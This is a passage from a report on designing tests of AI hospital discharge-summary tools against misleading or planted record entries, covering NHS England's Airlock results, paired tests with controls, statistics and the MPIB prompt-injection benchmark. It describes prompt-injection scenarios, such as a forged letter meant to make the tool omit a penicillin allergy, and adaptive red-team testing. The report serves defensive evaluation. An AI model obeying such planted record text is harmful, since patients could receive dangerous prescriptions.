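### Is "Safe Summarisation" the same tool?

NHS England also entered a product called Safe Summarisation in the AI Airlock, the MHRA programme that studied TORTUS. NHS England developed both Safe Summarisation and the discharge summary tool on the FDP, and both use commercial language models to summarise hospital notes for a clinician to review. MHRA lists Safe Summarisation under "Patient Discharge summaries".

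But NHS England's account of the work, in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), names neither Chelsea and Westminster nor the discharge tool. It describes a prototype without an established user base, although the trust's doctors were using the discharge tool for much of that period. Safe Summarisation also has wider uses, including clinical coding, handovers and team meetings. The questions for evaluating its summaries cover medication changes and safety-netting advice, which the discharge tool leaves to doctors.

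The published documents therefore don't establish that the products are the same. The two may share code or methods, but results for one can't count as results for the other. Writing for the platform team in *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock*, Templeman-Coleman (2026) describes the summarisation tool as a "test case" for managing updates that used only synthetic data.

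### What the Airlock work tested

In Safe Summarisation, a model first extracts word-for-word quotations from the notes for each section of the summary. Software checks the quotations against the notes, and further model calls turn the quotations into a summary. A final call lists points for the user to check, including possible errors in the summary and inconsistencies in the notes. The user sees this list beside the summary and the notes, and can accept each section, edit it or have someone rewrite it.

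The quotation check should catch invented text, but a forged or outdated sentence would pass because it is in the notes. The list of inconsistencies is more promising because, if the cardiologist's letter were among the notes, the list could include the conflict between "no known drug allergies" and the emergency doctor's admission note. It would probably miss the apixaban error, because the tool reads only notes from the current stay and the clinic note that ended the course dates from 2024.

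The Airlock tests checked whether NHS England could detect and control the effects of updates. In one test, the team replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and scored the summaries with another model call. Completeness and conciseness improved, readability fell, and the other scores did not change significantly.

To compare the scores, the team used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions:

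$$D=\max_x |F_1(x)-F_2(x)|$$

Here $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ are the shares of summaries from the old and new versions that score $x$ or less. If 30% of the old summaries and 10% of the new ones score 0.8 or less for completeness, the gap at $x = 0.8$ is 0.2. The test is a reasonable way to detect a change that affects many patients, but it would almost certainly miss the effect of a forged letter that changed one summary in 1,000, which could move the distribution by at most 0.001.

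Summaries also score higher for being faithful to the notes. One of the scores, "groundedness", is the share of sentences that the notes directly support. A summary might even score lower on completeness if it left out the apixaban plan. When the team ran the same notes through the tool 500 times, groundedness stayed at 1.0 but completeness varied widely, and NHS England concluded that its measure of completeness was probably inadequate.

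The team's alternative used 49 questions that clinicians helped write. A model answers each question twice, once from the notes and once from the summary, and software compares the meanings of the two answers. One question asks about allergies. If a planted instruction removed Mrs Hale's allergy from the summary, only the notes would contain an answer, so the score for that question should be zero. A persuasive entry is harder to catch this way. If the forged letter claimed that a specialist had ruled out the allergy, the model might treat the claim as true when answering from the notes, and the two answers would match.

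Monitoring showed a similar weakness in another test, in which the team introduced an invented disease into the notes halfway through a four-week period. The monitoring didn't detect the change, partly because the summarising model could infer what the term meant from context, and partly because the model scoring the summaries had no information about the disease either. The scores fell only after the team removed symptoms and other context from the notes.

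NHS England did not test for bias or weigh errors by severity, and it writes that these tests "should have been included". It did not complete its planned test of over-reliance, although a related project recorded how much clinicians edited summaries. All the main tests used synthetic notes, and none involved doctors working under time pressure.

The work also leaves the status of future updates unclear. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants at a February 2026 workshop thought switching to a different version of a model would usually fall outside a pre-agreed plan for updates. The new legal provisions for such plans don't cover Class I devices, though NHS England could still follow its plan voluntarily.

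### Misleading entries

The closest published work on misleading record entries for the discharge tool itself is NHS England's *Synthetic Clinical Notes*, a project to generate notes about invented patients. A model first creates a patient's journey through hospital, then writes a note for each event. The software adds typing errors and abbreviations at rates that depend on which fictional clinician is writing. The project page also mentions contradictory diagnoses as a kind of "noise" that such notes could introduce in a controlled way.

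A contradictory diagnosis would be a good test of how the tool handles an honest mistake, like the registrar's uncorrected note that Mrs Hale had a pulmonary embolism. However, the page gives no results for the discharge tool and describes no step that adds contradictions to the notes. Another model checks that each note is faithful to the planned journey, which might remove any contradiction that was not already in the journey. NHS England says the notes are "not intended for comprehensive assurance" and will supplement real data. It also suggests turning real failures into synthetic cases that trusts could share, which would be a practical way to reuse a case like the apixaban error.

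Neither this project nor the Airlock case study reports a test with planted instructions or persuasive entries. The Airlock could have included such a test, since TORTUS used the same programme to test its guardrail against prompt injection.

The discharge tool may have been tested in this way without the results being published. The unpublished performance study might include contradictory records, and the team may have kept security results private to avoid helping attackers. A final DPIA, or an entry in the government's register of algorithmic tools, could also describe such tests. Until NHS England publishes the results, a trust considering the tool would have to ask for them, along with the hazard log and a list of the document types that reach the model.

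## How should a test of record influence be designed and measured?

A hospital can test record influence by giving a tool two copies of the same record that differ in one respect, then having clinicians grade the drafts without knowing which copy each came from. This needs no access to the model, so it works with the NHS discharge tool or any other product. The difficult parts are deciding beforehand how each change should affect the draft, separating its effect from ordinary variation, and using enough records to draw conclusions about rare errors.

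Few studies of medical summaries examine harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites a review in which only one of 30 studies analysed risks to patients.

### Three paired tests

Software testers often have to check programs when nobody knows the right answer. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online version of a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, proposes running the program again on a related input and checking whether the two outputs are related as they should be. For example, a program that calculates the straight-line distance between two towns should give the same answer when the towns are swapped, and a tester can check this without knowing the distance. The method suits discharge summaries because no single draft is correct for Mrs Hale, but a doctor can say how changing one entry should affect the draft.

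Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the idea to language software. Their invariance tests use a change that shouldn't affect the output, and their directional expectation tests use one that should move it in a known direction. They ran both on commercial programs that rate whether a text is positive or negative. One program changed its rating in 20.8% of cases when the researchers swapped one place name for another. In 34.6% of cases, it rated a message to an airline as more positive after they added an insult. The method also helped a company team find new faults in a product it had already tested extensively.

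Patient records call for one more test, in which the change creates a conflict and the draft should point it out. This is a kind of directional test, but it deserves its own result because a tool could do well on the others while silently choosing between conflicting entries. For Mrs Hale, the three tests could look like this:

| Test | Change to the record | What the draft should do |
|---|---|---|
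| Output stays the same | The scanned letter gains a line meant to make the tool leave out her penicillin allergy | List the allergy, and everything else, as before |
| Output changes in a stated direction | A nurse records a widespread rash after doxycycline | Report the rash and keep everything that is still true |
| Output flags a conflict | The ward note gains the copied plan to continue apixaban, although the 2024 clinic note says the course is complete | Mention both entries and ask the doctor to check |

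"The same" means the same clinical content, since the wording will vary between runs. Testers can list the diagnoses, allergies, current drugs and follow-up in each draft and compare the lists. They also need the unchanged version for the conflict test, because a tool that attached a warning to every drug would otherwise get full marks.

A tool that ignored scanned letters would pass the test in the first row but fail a directional test in which the cardiologist's letter reported severe heart failure instead of mild.

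Directional tests can be hard for models to pass. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) altered 300 CT and MRI reports and had six models summarise them for patients. GPT-5-mini, which has since been superseded, was the most faithful of the six. When the researchers substituted terms in the reports, about 40% of its summaries fully reflected the new terms and another 42–43% partly reflected them. When the researchers removed findings instead, 87–90% of its summaries reflected the change.

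Some of those misses may be harmless, because a patient doesn't need every adjective, and some reports had up to 16 substitutions. But GPT-5-mini also failed to reflect 22.3% of the changes to how certain the radiologist was. In a discharge summary, such an error could present Mrs Hale's suspected pulmonary embolism as confirmed.

### Preparing the records

The whole protocol has six steps:

1. Write down who could add what to the record.
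2. Choose the base records.
3. State the expected effect of each change, and have clinicians check it.
4. Build matched versions of each record, including a harmless control.
5. Run the whole tool several times on each version.
6. Have clinicians grade the drafts blind.

The statement of who could write what keeps the test realistic. For Mrs Hale's hospital, it might list a stranger who can post a one-page letter but can't see the resulting draft, a patient who can send portal messages and will receive a copy of the summary, and a ward doctor who can write a note under their own name. It should also cover honest mistakes, such as copying forward an old plan. The test should exclude text in the developer's instructions, because nobody can put it there by writing in the record.

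The base records should cover the kinds of patients the tool will be used for, including patients with long histories, patients treated by several specialties and patients whose records already contain conflicting entries. Each patient should appear only once, since the records of two admissions of the same person share much of their text. Most of the records can be synthetic, within the legal limits described in "Do data protection and security checks cover what the record says?".

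Testers should first run the tool on the unaltered records. If its output already omits a patient's allergy, adding a forged letter to the record can't cause that omission, and the unchanged output would make the tool look resistant to the letter. Testers should count these records separately.

Testers should write down the expected effects before anyone sees a draft. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) suggests basing each expectation on a clinical guideline, keeping altered values within plausible limits, and having two or three doctors review the expectation. Those with less than 80% agreement would be revised or dropped. With so few reviewers, this seems to require unanimous agreement. The paper's pilot, on programs that predict heart disease, had not yet included that review.

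### A harmless insertion as a control

Suppose a forged passage adds 40 words to Mrs Hale's letter, and the request for an echocardiogram disappears from the draft. The passage's content may have influenced the model, or its length alone may have changed where the software splits the letter, so that retrieval no longer selected the paragraph about the echocardiogram.

To tell these apart, testers need a control version of the record with 40 harmless words, such as a few sentences about her cataract operation, in the same place, in the same style and under the same author's name. Comparing the control with the original record shows the effect of inserting any text, and comparing it with the manipulated version shows the effect of the claims in the forged passage.

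The closest published example of such a design is Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci's *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026). They took 300 real hospital admissions, one per patient, from a public American database and had seven models write the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. In one experiment they inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes. As controls, they inserted copied human text or standard filler of the same length at the same points.

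The AI summaries made the drafts worse, but the controls left them about as good as before, so length did not cause the decline. When summaries made up half of the record, an AI judge rated the main model's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied snippets. This difference was only about half the variation between runs for a single summary, so a tester who compared one pair of drafts would probably have missed it.

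In another experiment, the researchers had a model rewrite a passage and add a diagnosis that was absent from the record, worded as an open possibility. The control contained the same rewritten passage without the diagnosis. They calculated how often the diagnosis carried through to the draft:

$$\pi=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i(\text{altered})\,[1-m_i(\text{control})]$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the draft for record $i$ mentions the diagnosis and 0 if it doesn't, so a case counts only if the diagnosis appears with the altered record and not with the control. For the main model, the rate was 24.6% for diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% for unrelated ones. Standard quality scores did not detectably change, so a hospital that tracked only those scores would not have noticed the effect.

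In Liu and colleagues' work, the rate for related diagnoses fell to 10.2% when a different model wrote the additions, but that model also wrote much less, and additions of similar length carried through at similar rates. Testers should therefore use additions of realistic length and report the length. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases thought that only 14 of the additions were diagnoses the record didn't support. If clinicians had checked the additions before the experiment, the researchers could have replaced the other ten.

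The formula doesn't count cases in which the error appears only with the control. This hardly matters when the error is a diagnosis that the control record never mentions. But any draft can omit an allergy by chance, so testers looking for omissions should subtract the cases in which only the control draft omits it.

### Running the whole tool

Testers should run the product as staff use it, with its own retrieval, prompts, filters and settings. Each run should start in a new session, in case the tool retains information from earlier ones. Testers should run the versions of the record in random order, so that a busy period on the supplier's server doesn't affect one version more than another. If the supplier allows it, they should also save everything the model received on each run. Otherwise, when a draft doesn't change, they can't tell whether the entry had no effect or never reached the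 model.

A null test and a positive control can show whether the test itself works. The null test compares two sets of runs on identical inputs and should find no difference. The positive control is a change that should certainly affect the output, such as replacing pneumonia with a kidney infection throughout Mrs Hale's record. If the draft still reports pneumonia, the test software is probably feeding the tool the wrong file, and none of the "resisted" results can be trusted. Both checks are part of an earlier method by Kaplan, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts to measure changes in a model's behaviour.

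In Kaplan's method, testers also set equivalence bounds in advance, based on the largest difference they would treat as negligible. The bounds matter when the output should stay the same, because a small test can easily find no significant difference even when the true difference is large. To claim that nothing changed, testers need a confidence interval that lies entirely within the bounds.

### Grading the drafts

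Two clinicians should grade each draft separately, in random order, without knowing which version of the record it came from. For manipulated entries, they can grade against the original record. For genuine additions, such as the nurse's note about the rash, they also need to see the new entry, so they can't be fully blinded. Using a fixed list of questions, such as whether the draft lists the penicillin allergy, reduces the bias this can introduce.

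*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) offers a grading scheme that hospitals could adapt. Fifty doctors compared AI-written notes with transcripts of consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

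Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% contained made-up content, and 44% of those errors (84) were major. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes omitted 3.45%, and about 17% of those omissions (286) were major. Major omissions therefore outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one, even though a smaller share of omissions were major. A grader who only checks whether each line of a draft has support in the record will miss most of the major errors, so someone also has to check whether the draft leaves out anything important from the record.

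All of the researchers worked for TORTUS, the maker of the AI scribe in the MHRA's Airlock programme. Others can still use the grading scheme, but the low error rates are a company's results for its own methods. They also come from one model, GPT-4, and from mock consultations rather than patient records.

The scheme then combines the severity of each error with its likelihood, as device makers do. Its lowest likelihood category covers everything below 1%, so an error that occurs in 1 in 110 drafts gets the same label as an error that occurs in 1 in 100,000. Testers should report the actual rate as well.

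Records also need some error types that consultations don't. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborn babies, sorts errors into omissions, unsupported statements and contradictions of the record. Mrs Hale's apixaban line doesn't fit neatly, because one entry supports it and another contradicts it. A grading sheet for record influence could use these five types:

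| Error | Example from a draft for Mrs Hale |
|---|---|
| Omission | Her penicillin allergy is missing |
| Unsupported statement | She had a stroke, which no entry mentions |
| Contradiction | Her pneumonia was on the left, although the notes say the right |
| Entry repeated despite evidence against it | Continue apixaban for leg clot |
| Lost uncertainty | "Pulmonary embolism" where the only note said "?PE" |

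Graders should record the severity of each error. After grading, testers can add whether the error was the change that the manipulated entry was meant to produce. For example, a forged passage meant to remove the allergy from the draft might fail to do so but still cause the draft to omit the echocardiogram.

### Can an AI judge replace the clinicians?

Grading takes a lot of clinicians' time. If testers make three versions of each of 200 records and run each version five times, they will have 3,000 drafts. Two clinicians who each spend five minutes on every draft would need a combined 500 hours. Many researchers therefore use another language model as the judge.

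The evidence that AI judges agree with clinicians is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' study, one clinician checked 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the AI judge on 22. Paschali and colleagues compared their AI judge with two trainee radiologists, using a score on which 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.55–0.56 between the judge and the radiologists, and 0.53 between the two radiologists. The judge therefore agreed with the radiologists about as well as they agreed with each other, but that level of agreement is low. The questions may have been too vague for anyone to answer consistently. A specific question, such as "Does the draft list penicillin as an allergy?", should produce better agreement than one about overall faithfulness.

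Automatic comparison also raises false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), which ran 561,297 groups of related inputs through three models, reports that they remain a major problem because language is ambiguous. A clinician should therefore check each apparent failure before anyone counts it, and should also check a random sample of the apparent passes.

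Testers can check the judge with drafts whose errors they already know. *EvalSense* (2026) does something similar with clinical notes, rewriting some to keep their meaning and others to change it. A hospital could delete the allergy from 50 good drafts and see how many of the omissions the judge catches. The judge should never read the manipulated entry, because the entry could influence it too.

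A control also cancels out some of the judge's errors. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful drafts, $s$ the share of harmful drafts that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless drafts that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports a rate of

$$r = sh + f(1-h) = f + (s-f)h$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both versions, subtracting the control removes the separate $f$:

$$r_{\text{manipulated}}-r_{\text{control}}=(s-f)(h_{\text{manipulated}}-h_{\text{control}})$$

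For example, a judge that catches 80% of harmful drafts and wrongly flags 2% of the others would measure a true excess of 9 percentage points as about 7, making the entry look less dangerous than it is. This calculation fails if the judge's error rates differ between the two versions, as they might if a persuasive entry produces errors that are harder to spot.

### How many records, and how many runs?

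The numbers in this part are illustrative. Suppose testers run a tool once on each version of 200 records, and clinicians find harmful outputs in 18 records with the manipulated entry and 4 with the control. The excess is $(18-4)/200$, or 7 percentage points. Reporting only the first rate (18 in 200, or 9%) would attribute to the entry some errors that the tool makes anyway.

Because the records are paired, testers can also ask how likely such a result is by chance. Suppose 3 records had harmful drafts with both versions. That leaves 15 with harm only from the manipulated version and 1 with harm only from the control. If the entry had no effect, each of those 16 records would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 tests. This is McNemar's test, which Saukkoriipi and colleagues used to compare models on the same questions.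 An approximate 95% confidence interval for the excess is

$$0.07 \pm 1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{15+1-(15-1)^2/200}}{200}$$

or about 3 to 11 percentage points. The entry almost certainly does some harm, but the test can't say whether it harms one draft in 30 or one in 9.

If a test finds no failures in 300 independent records, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, by the same $3/n$ rule that applies to audits. This bound applies only to the kinds of entry tested.

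Repeated runs of the same record add less information than new records. If Mrs Hale's first draft omits her allergy, her second probably will too. Statisticians express this likeness as a within-record correlation, $\rho$, from 0 (runs of the same record are no more alike than runs of different ones) to 1 (they always agree). With $m$ records and $k$ runs of each, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision is

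$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For 100 records run 5 times each, with a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same record, the effective sample size is $500/3.4$, or about 147. Even an unlimited number of runs on those 100 records would provide no more information than about 167 independent runs. Repeats are still useful because they distinguish a tool that fails on every record one time in five from one that always fails on a fifth of records. The second tool has a fault that an engineer can reproduce and investigate.

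Testers who treated all 500 runs as independent would calculate a standard error 46% too small, making their results look more certain than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that account for both pairing and repeated runs.

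The number of records a test needs depends on the smallest effect worth finding. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, estimates this number with a standard approximation. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 9%, testers need about 160 records in each version. For a rise from 2% to 4%, they need about 1,140. Pairing can reduce these numbers, but a single hospital will probably find only large effects. The manufacturer, or several hospitals pooling their results, should test for smaller ones.

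The software also corrects for making many comparisons. Without that correction, a hospital that tested 20 harmless kinds of entry, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect one to look dangerous.

### What MPIB measures

*MPIB*, the benchmark for medical prompt injection, shows how much the choice of measure and judge can change a result. Its 9,697 cases come from two sets of medical questions, one based on licensing exams and the other on research abstracts. Most contain no attack, but 644 have a direct injection, placed in the user's question, and 582 have an indirect one, placed in a document supplied with the question. The researchers kept a tenth of the cases for testing, so each of the 13 models in the main experiment was tested on 67 direct attacks and 64 indirect ones.

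In *MPIB*, an AI judge graded each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical). The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases graded 2 or more, which means the answer could at least mislead someone. The clinical harm event rate is the share graded 3 or more, which means the answer could cause serious harm. Neither rate measures whether the model did what the attacker wanted, so *MPIB*'s attack success rate isn't comparable with the one in MedMisBench, which counts how often a false sentence turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

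These are some results for indirect attacks without any defence:

| Model | Attack success rate | Clinical harm event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 92.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (tested later) | 40.6% | 0.0% |

Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B look equally vulnerable by attack success rate, but the judge rated far more of the Llama model's answers as seriously harmful. A hospital should report both attack success and serious harm. It should also check how many answers each rate is based on. Qwen's 1.6% rate of serious harm is one answer in 64, so its true rate could be as high as about 8%.

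The weakest part is the judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, an older model that gave only 72.8% of its 8,515 verdicts on attacked cases in a valid format. The researchers counted the invalid verdicts as harmful, which is cautious but mixes the judge's faults with those of the model under test. For example, Meditron-7B has a harm rate of 98.5% under direct attack, but the paper's other figures imply that the judge returned a valid verdict on only 8 of that model's 67 answers and rated 7 of them harmful. If the 59 invalid verdicts counted as harmless, the rate would be 10.4%.

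Other judges scored the same answers differently. For direct attacks on Qwen-2.5-72B, the main judge found serious harm in 59.7% of the answers on which it gave a valid verdict, while Qwen-2.5-32B and Mixtral-8x7B found none. The ranking of the 13 models also depended on the judge. For serious harm from indirect attacks, the main judge's ranking correlated well with Llama-3.1-70B's (0.86, where 1 means the same order) but much less with Qwen-2.5-32B's (0.46).

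Two physicians also graded 300 answers and agreed on 97.3% of them about whether there was serious harm. As the paper acknowledges, this measures the physicians' agreement with each other, not the AI judge's agreement with them. Separating moderate from serious harm is worth copying, but the absolute rates depend too much on the judge for a hospital to rely on them.

*MPIB* also assumes that retrieval has already selected the planted document. In a small check, three search methods consistently ranked it among the top three of ten documents. Picking three at random would include it 30% of the time, and a real record may contain hundreds of notes, so the check is weak evidence of how often a forged letter would reach a clinical tool's model.

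### From a test result to a risk

To estimate how often a manipulated entry would get all the way into a signed summary, testers can multiply three probabilities:

$$P(\text{signed error})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{steers}\mid\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{missed}\mid\text{steers})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". With illustrative values of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.40, the result is 3%, or 3 in every 100 manipulated entries. This is not a rate per patient, because no test can show how often someone will write such an entry.

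Different tests measure different parts of this chain:

| Test | What it measures | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the entry appears in the saved context | Retrieval | 30% |
| Put the entry straight into the context, as *MPIB* does, and subtract the control | Steering after retrieval | 25% |
| Run the whole tool on altered records and subtract the control | Retrieval and steering together | 7.5% |
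| Give doctors steered drafts to review in normal working conditions | Errors that review misses | 40% |

A supplier that quotes 7.5% and one that quotes 25% may therefore have equally vulnerable products, so buyers should ask which test produced each figure.

Testers should also work out the chain separately for each type of entry and then combine the results, because multiplying averages across types can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of the retrieved entries are planted instructions, which steer 40% of drafts but produce such odd results that doctors miss only 10% of the errors. The other half are persuasive entries, which steer only 10% of drafts, but doctors miss 70% of the errors. On average the entries steer 25% of drafts, and the plain average of the two miss rates is 40%, as in the chain above. Multiplying these averages suggests that 10% of retrieved entries end in a signed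 error, but the true share is 5.5% (the average of 4% and 7%). With other numbers, multiplying the averages could make a tool look safer than it is.

The last probability is the hardest to measure, because doctors who know they are being tested will check more carefully. Testers can mix steered drafts with ordinary ones and set a realistic time limit. Even then, doctors reviewing an invented patient have no memory of the patient to help them notice a mistake, as Mrs Hale's doctors would after five days on the ward.

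### Testers who adapt

A fixed list of manipulated entries is good for comparing two versions of a tool, because the test stays the same. But it understates the risk from a determined attacker, who can rewrite an entry that fails. Developers may also have trained their models on a published list.

Retrieval is the clearest example because Chang and colleagues had to adapt planted text to get it past the search step. A hospital that tested only unadapted text would enter 0 for retrieval in the chain and conclude that the tool was perfectly safe. Adapted text also got past the defences the researchers tried.

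Old lists of test prompts have a similar weakness. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* recommends tests that change over time, and it includes 131 prompts that made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce false content every time. Prompts selected because one generation of models failed on them may be of little use for finding the weaknesses of the next.

A protocol can include adaptation by giving a small team, with at least one clinician and one security specialist, a fixed number of attempts. The team should have only the access set out in the protocol's first step. Testers playing a stranger who posts a letter shouldn't see any drafts. Testers playing a patient should see the finished summary, since a real patient receives a copy and could try again at the next admission.

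The team should develop its entries on practice records and then stop changing them. Someone else should then run the best entry on 200 fresh records, with controls, and that result is the one to report. If the team reported its practice results instead, luck would inflate the figure. Suppose a team tries 50 useless entries on 20 practice records each, and the tool makes a harmful error in 2% of drafts anyway. There is about a 30% chance that at least one entry will seem to work on three or more of its 20 records.

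The report should give the fixed-list and adaptive results side by side, with the number of attempts, the team's access and the types of entry that worked. It should leave out the wording of those entries so that nobody can reuse it. If the team found nothing in 50 attempts, the report should include that number with the result, because an attacker may be willing to make 500.

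## What result is good enough, and when must the test be repeated?

A test result is good enough when the remaining errors are acceptable given the harm they could cause, so no single failure rate suits every tool. A hospital can tolerate a draft that omits a detail about an old cataract operation, but it shouldn't rely on a model alone to preserve a penicillin allergy. A result applies only to the version of the tool that was tested. A new model, a changed prompt or a new source of documents can make it out of date.

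### From test result to safety case

In England, hospitals and suppliers justify the decision to deploy under two NHS clinical safety standards. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. Both apply whether or not the product is a medical device, so they cover many summary tools that device law does not. The 2018 versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, do not specify a test for manipulated entries. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so a hospital should check whether they have been replaced before it starts.

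Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management. It also keeps a hazard log and writes a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that the product is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The hospital can't simply adopt the manufacturer's safety case. A manufacturer might show that its tool treats letters from unconfirmed senders with caution, but that evidence doesn't apply to a hospital whose record system doesn't label such letters.

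Here is how a hospital might log the forged passage in Mrs Hale's letter. The test results are invented.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The discharge summary omits or denies a recorded penicillin allergy |
| Cause | Before a clerk scans an outside letter, someone adds a claim that a specialist has ruled out the allergy |
| Effect | The GP prescribes a penicillin and the patient has a severe reaction |
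| Severity | Major, because one patient could die |
| Likelihood before controls | High once such a letter is on file. The tool omitted or denied the allergy for 130 of 200 test records, and for 1 of 200 with harmless text in the same place |
| Initial risk | 4 out of 5, unacceptable |
| Controls | Software copies allergies from the allergy list. The doctor sees any conflicting entry beside them and confirms the allergy line |
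| Evidence | The allergy line was correct for all 200 records. Elsewhere in the draft, the model still wrote that the allergy had been ruled out for 12 of them, and doctors missed 3 of these |
| Remaining likelihood | Low |
| Remaining risk | 3 out of 5 |

The scores follow the example matrix in the guidance to the standards, in which a risk of 3 is acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical. Here it is practical, because the software could hold back any sentence about an allergy that doesn't match the allergy list until the doctor confirms it. The hospital should add that control and test again before it deploys the tool.

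If the next 200 records produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1.5%. That is too high to call negligible, so the likelihood stays at "low" and the risk stays at 3. The hospital could then accept that risk if it records why it can do nothing more.

### Why attackers need a different score

The likelihood rating in the log entry applies once somebody has filed the forged letter. Hazard logs normally also include an estimate of how often the cause occurs. That works for accidents, because a hospital can count how often doctors copy forward old plans and expect a similar number next year. But attacks may be absent for years and then become common within a week of someone publishing a method.

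Attackers also choose what to write. Suppose a tool resists 19 of 20 wordings completely and fails on the other one 40% of the time. If $p_i$ is the failure rate for wording $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of entries that use it, then

$$R_{\text{accident}}=\sum_i w_i p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{attack}}=\max_i p_i$$

Suppose one of 20 wordings makes the AI fail 40% of the time and the other 19 never do. If honest mistakes use all 20 wordings equally often, they cause a failure 2% of the time. An attacker who has found the weak wording succeeds 40% of the time and can use it at every hospital with the same product. Recording 2% for both would hide the more serious problem, so the log needs separate entries for honest mistakes and manipulation. The manipulation entry should give the success rate of the most successful attack the testers found and state what access it required.

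Experts advising the MHRA's AI Airlock warned that developers who rely on adversarial tests may prepare for rare conditions and miss ordinary variation. This is a good reason to test honest mistakes as thoroughly as attacks, but it doesn't justify averaging the two sets of results.

It also helps to ask what the attacker could achieve without the tool. If a forged letter would just as often deceive a doctor writing the summary by hand, the tool has added little risk at that hospital, and money might be better spent on checking letters.

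### Choosing a pass mark

The simplest pass mark is a fixed rate, such as a serious error in fewer than 1 in 100 drafts. Buyers can compare products against it, and manufacturers know what they must achieve. In a February 2025 workshop reported in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, participants suggested setting such thresholds before approval and monitoring them afterwards.

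But a manufacturer can meet a limit on one type of error by making more errors of another type. The workshop examined SmartGuideline, a tool from the company AutoMedica that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. It produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, whereas an ordinary GPT model produced 6 in 80. However, SmartGuideline wrongly said that it lacked the information to answer in 35 tests (10.5%), which the GPT model never did. A pass mark based only on invented content would have missed these omissions, which AutoMedica later worked to reduce. Omissions matter because a missing allergy could be worse for Mrs Hale than an invented cough.

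A fixed error limit may also require more accuracy than clinicians achieve. According to the MHRA, some of the Airlock's experts wanted automated transcription to make fewer than 1 error in 100, but clinicians said they could not guarantee that their own transcription was more than 99% accurate. The clinicians added that the severity of an error is often clear only afterwards. The MHRA concluded that current practice is the relevant comparison.

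One way to compare a tool with current practice is to give doctors the same altered records and ask some to write summaries by hand and others to use the tool. This comparison includes the doctor's review, so it measures what patients would experience. However, it is expensive, and a tool could pass because current practice is poor. Equal average error rates can also hide different risks, because doctors' errors tend to be scattered, while a tool may fail in the same way for every patient whose record contains a certain phrase.

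Some harms seem too serious to permit at any rate. A hospital could decide that a tool fails if it omits a single allergy in testing. This rule is easy to explain to patients, but no finite test can show that the true rate is zero, and a faulty tool is more likely to pass a smaller test. A tool that omits the allergy from 1% of drafts has a 61% chance of passing a test on 50 records and a 5% chance on 300. The hospital therefore has to fix the number of records before testing starts.

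The best choice is probably to use each rule where it works. These thresholds are illustrative:

| Possible harm | Rule for passing |
|---|---|
| A listed allergy is missing or denied, or the draft includes another patient's information | No failures in 300 records. After any failure, the developer adds a control in ordinary software and the hospital tests again |
| Another serious error caused by a record entry | For each type of entry, the upper 95% limit on the excess over the control is below 5 percentage points |
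| A minor error or omission | No more frequent, within an agreed margin, than in summaries that doctors write by hand from the same records |

The earlier example of 18 harmful drafts in 200, against 4 with the control, would fail the second rule, because the excess could be as high as 11 percentage points. Clinicians should set the limits before anyone sees the results. Otherwise they will be tempted to accept whatever the tool achieved.

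The MHRA's main finding on thresholds was that statistical significance is different from clinical importance. A hospital testing 100,000 summaries could detect a trivial fall in readability. A rise from zero to two missed allergies in 200 summaries would not be statistically significant, but it should stop the rollout. The MHRA also found that another language model is not sufficient as the only judge of a tool's output.

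A good average score can also hide poor performance for some groups of patients. This problem came up in the Airlock with DeepX AI, a tool for assessing skin lesions, which could score well overall but perform poorly on some skin tones. A summary tool might pass overall but fail for patients with long histories, whose records contain the most outdated plans. The hospital should apply its limits to each of these groups separately, which will require more records from each.

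### What should trigger a new test

The hospital and supplier should agree a list of triggers before the tool goes live:

| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It may follow or believe different text | All the paired tests |
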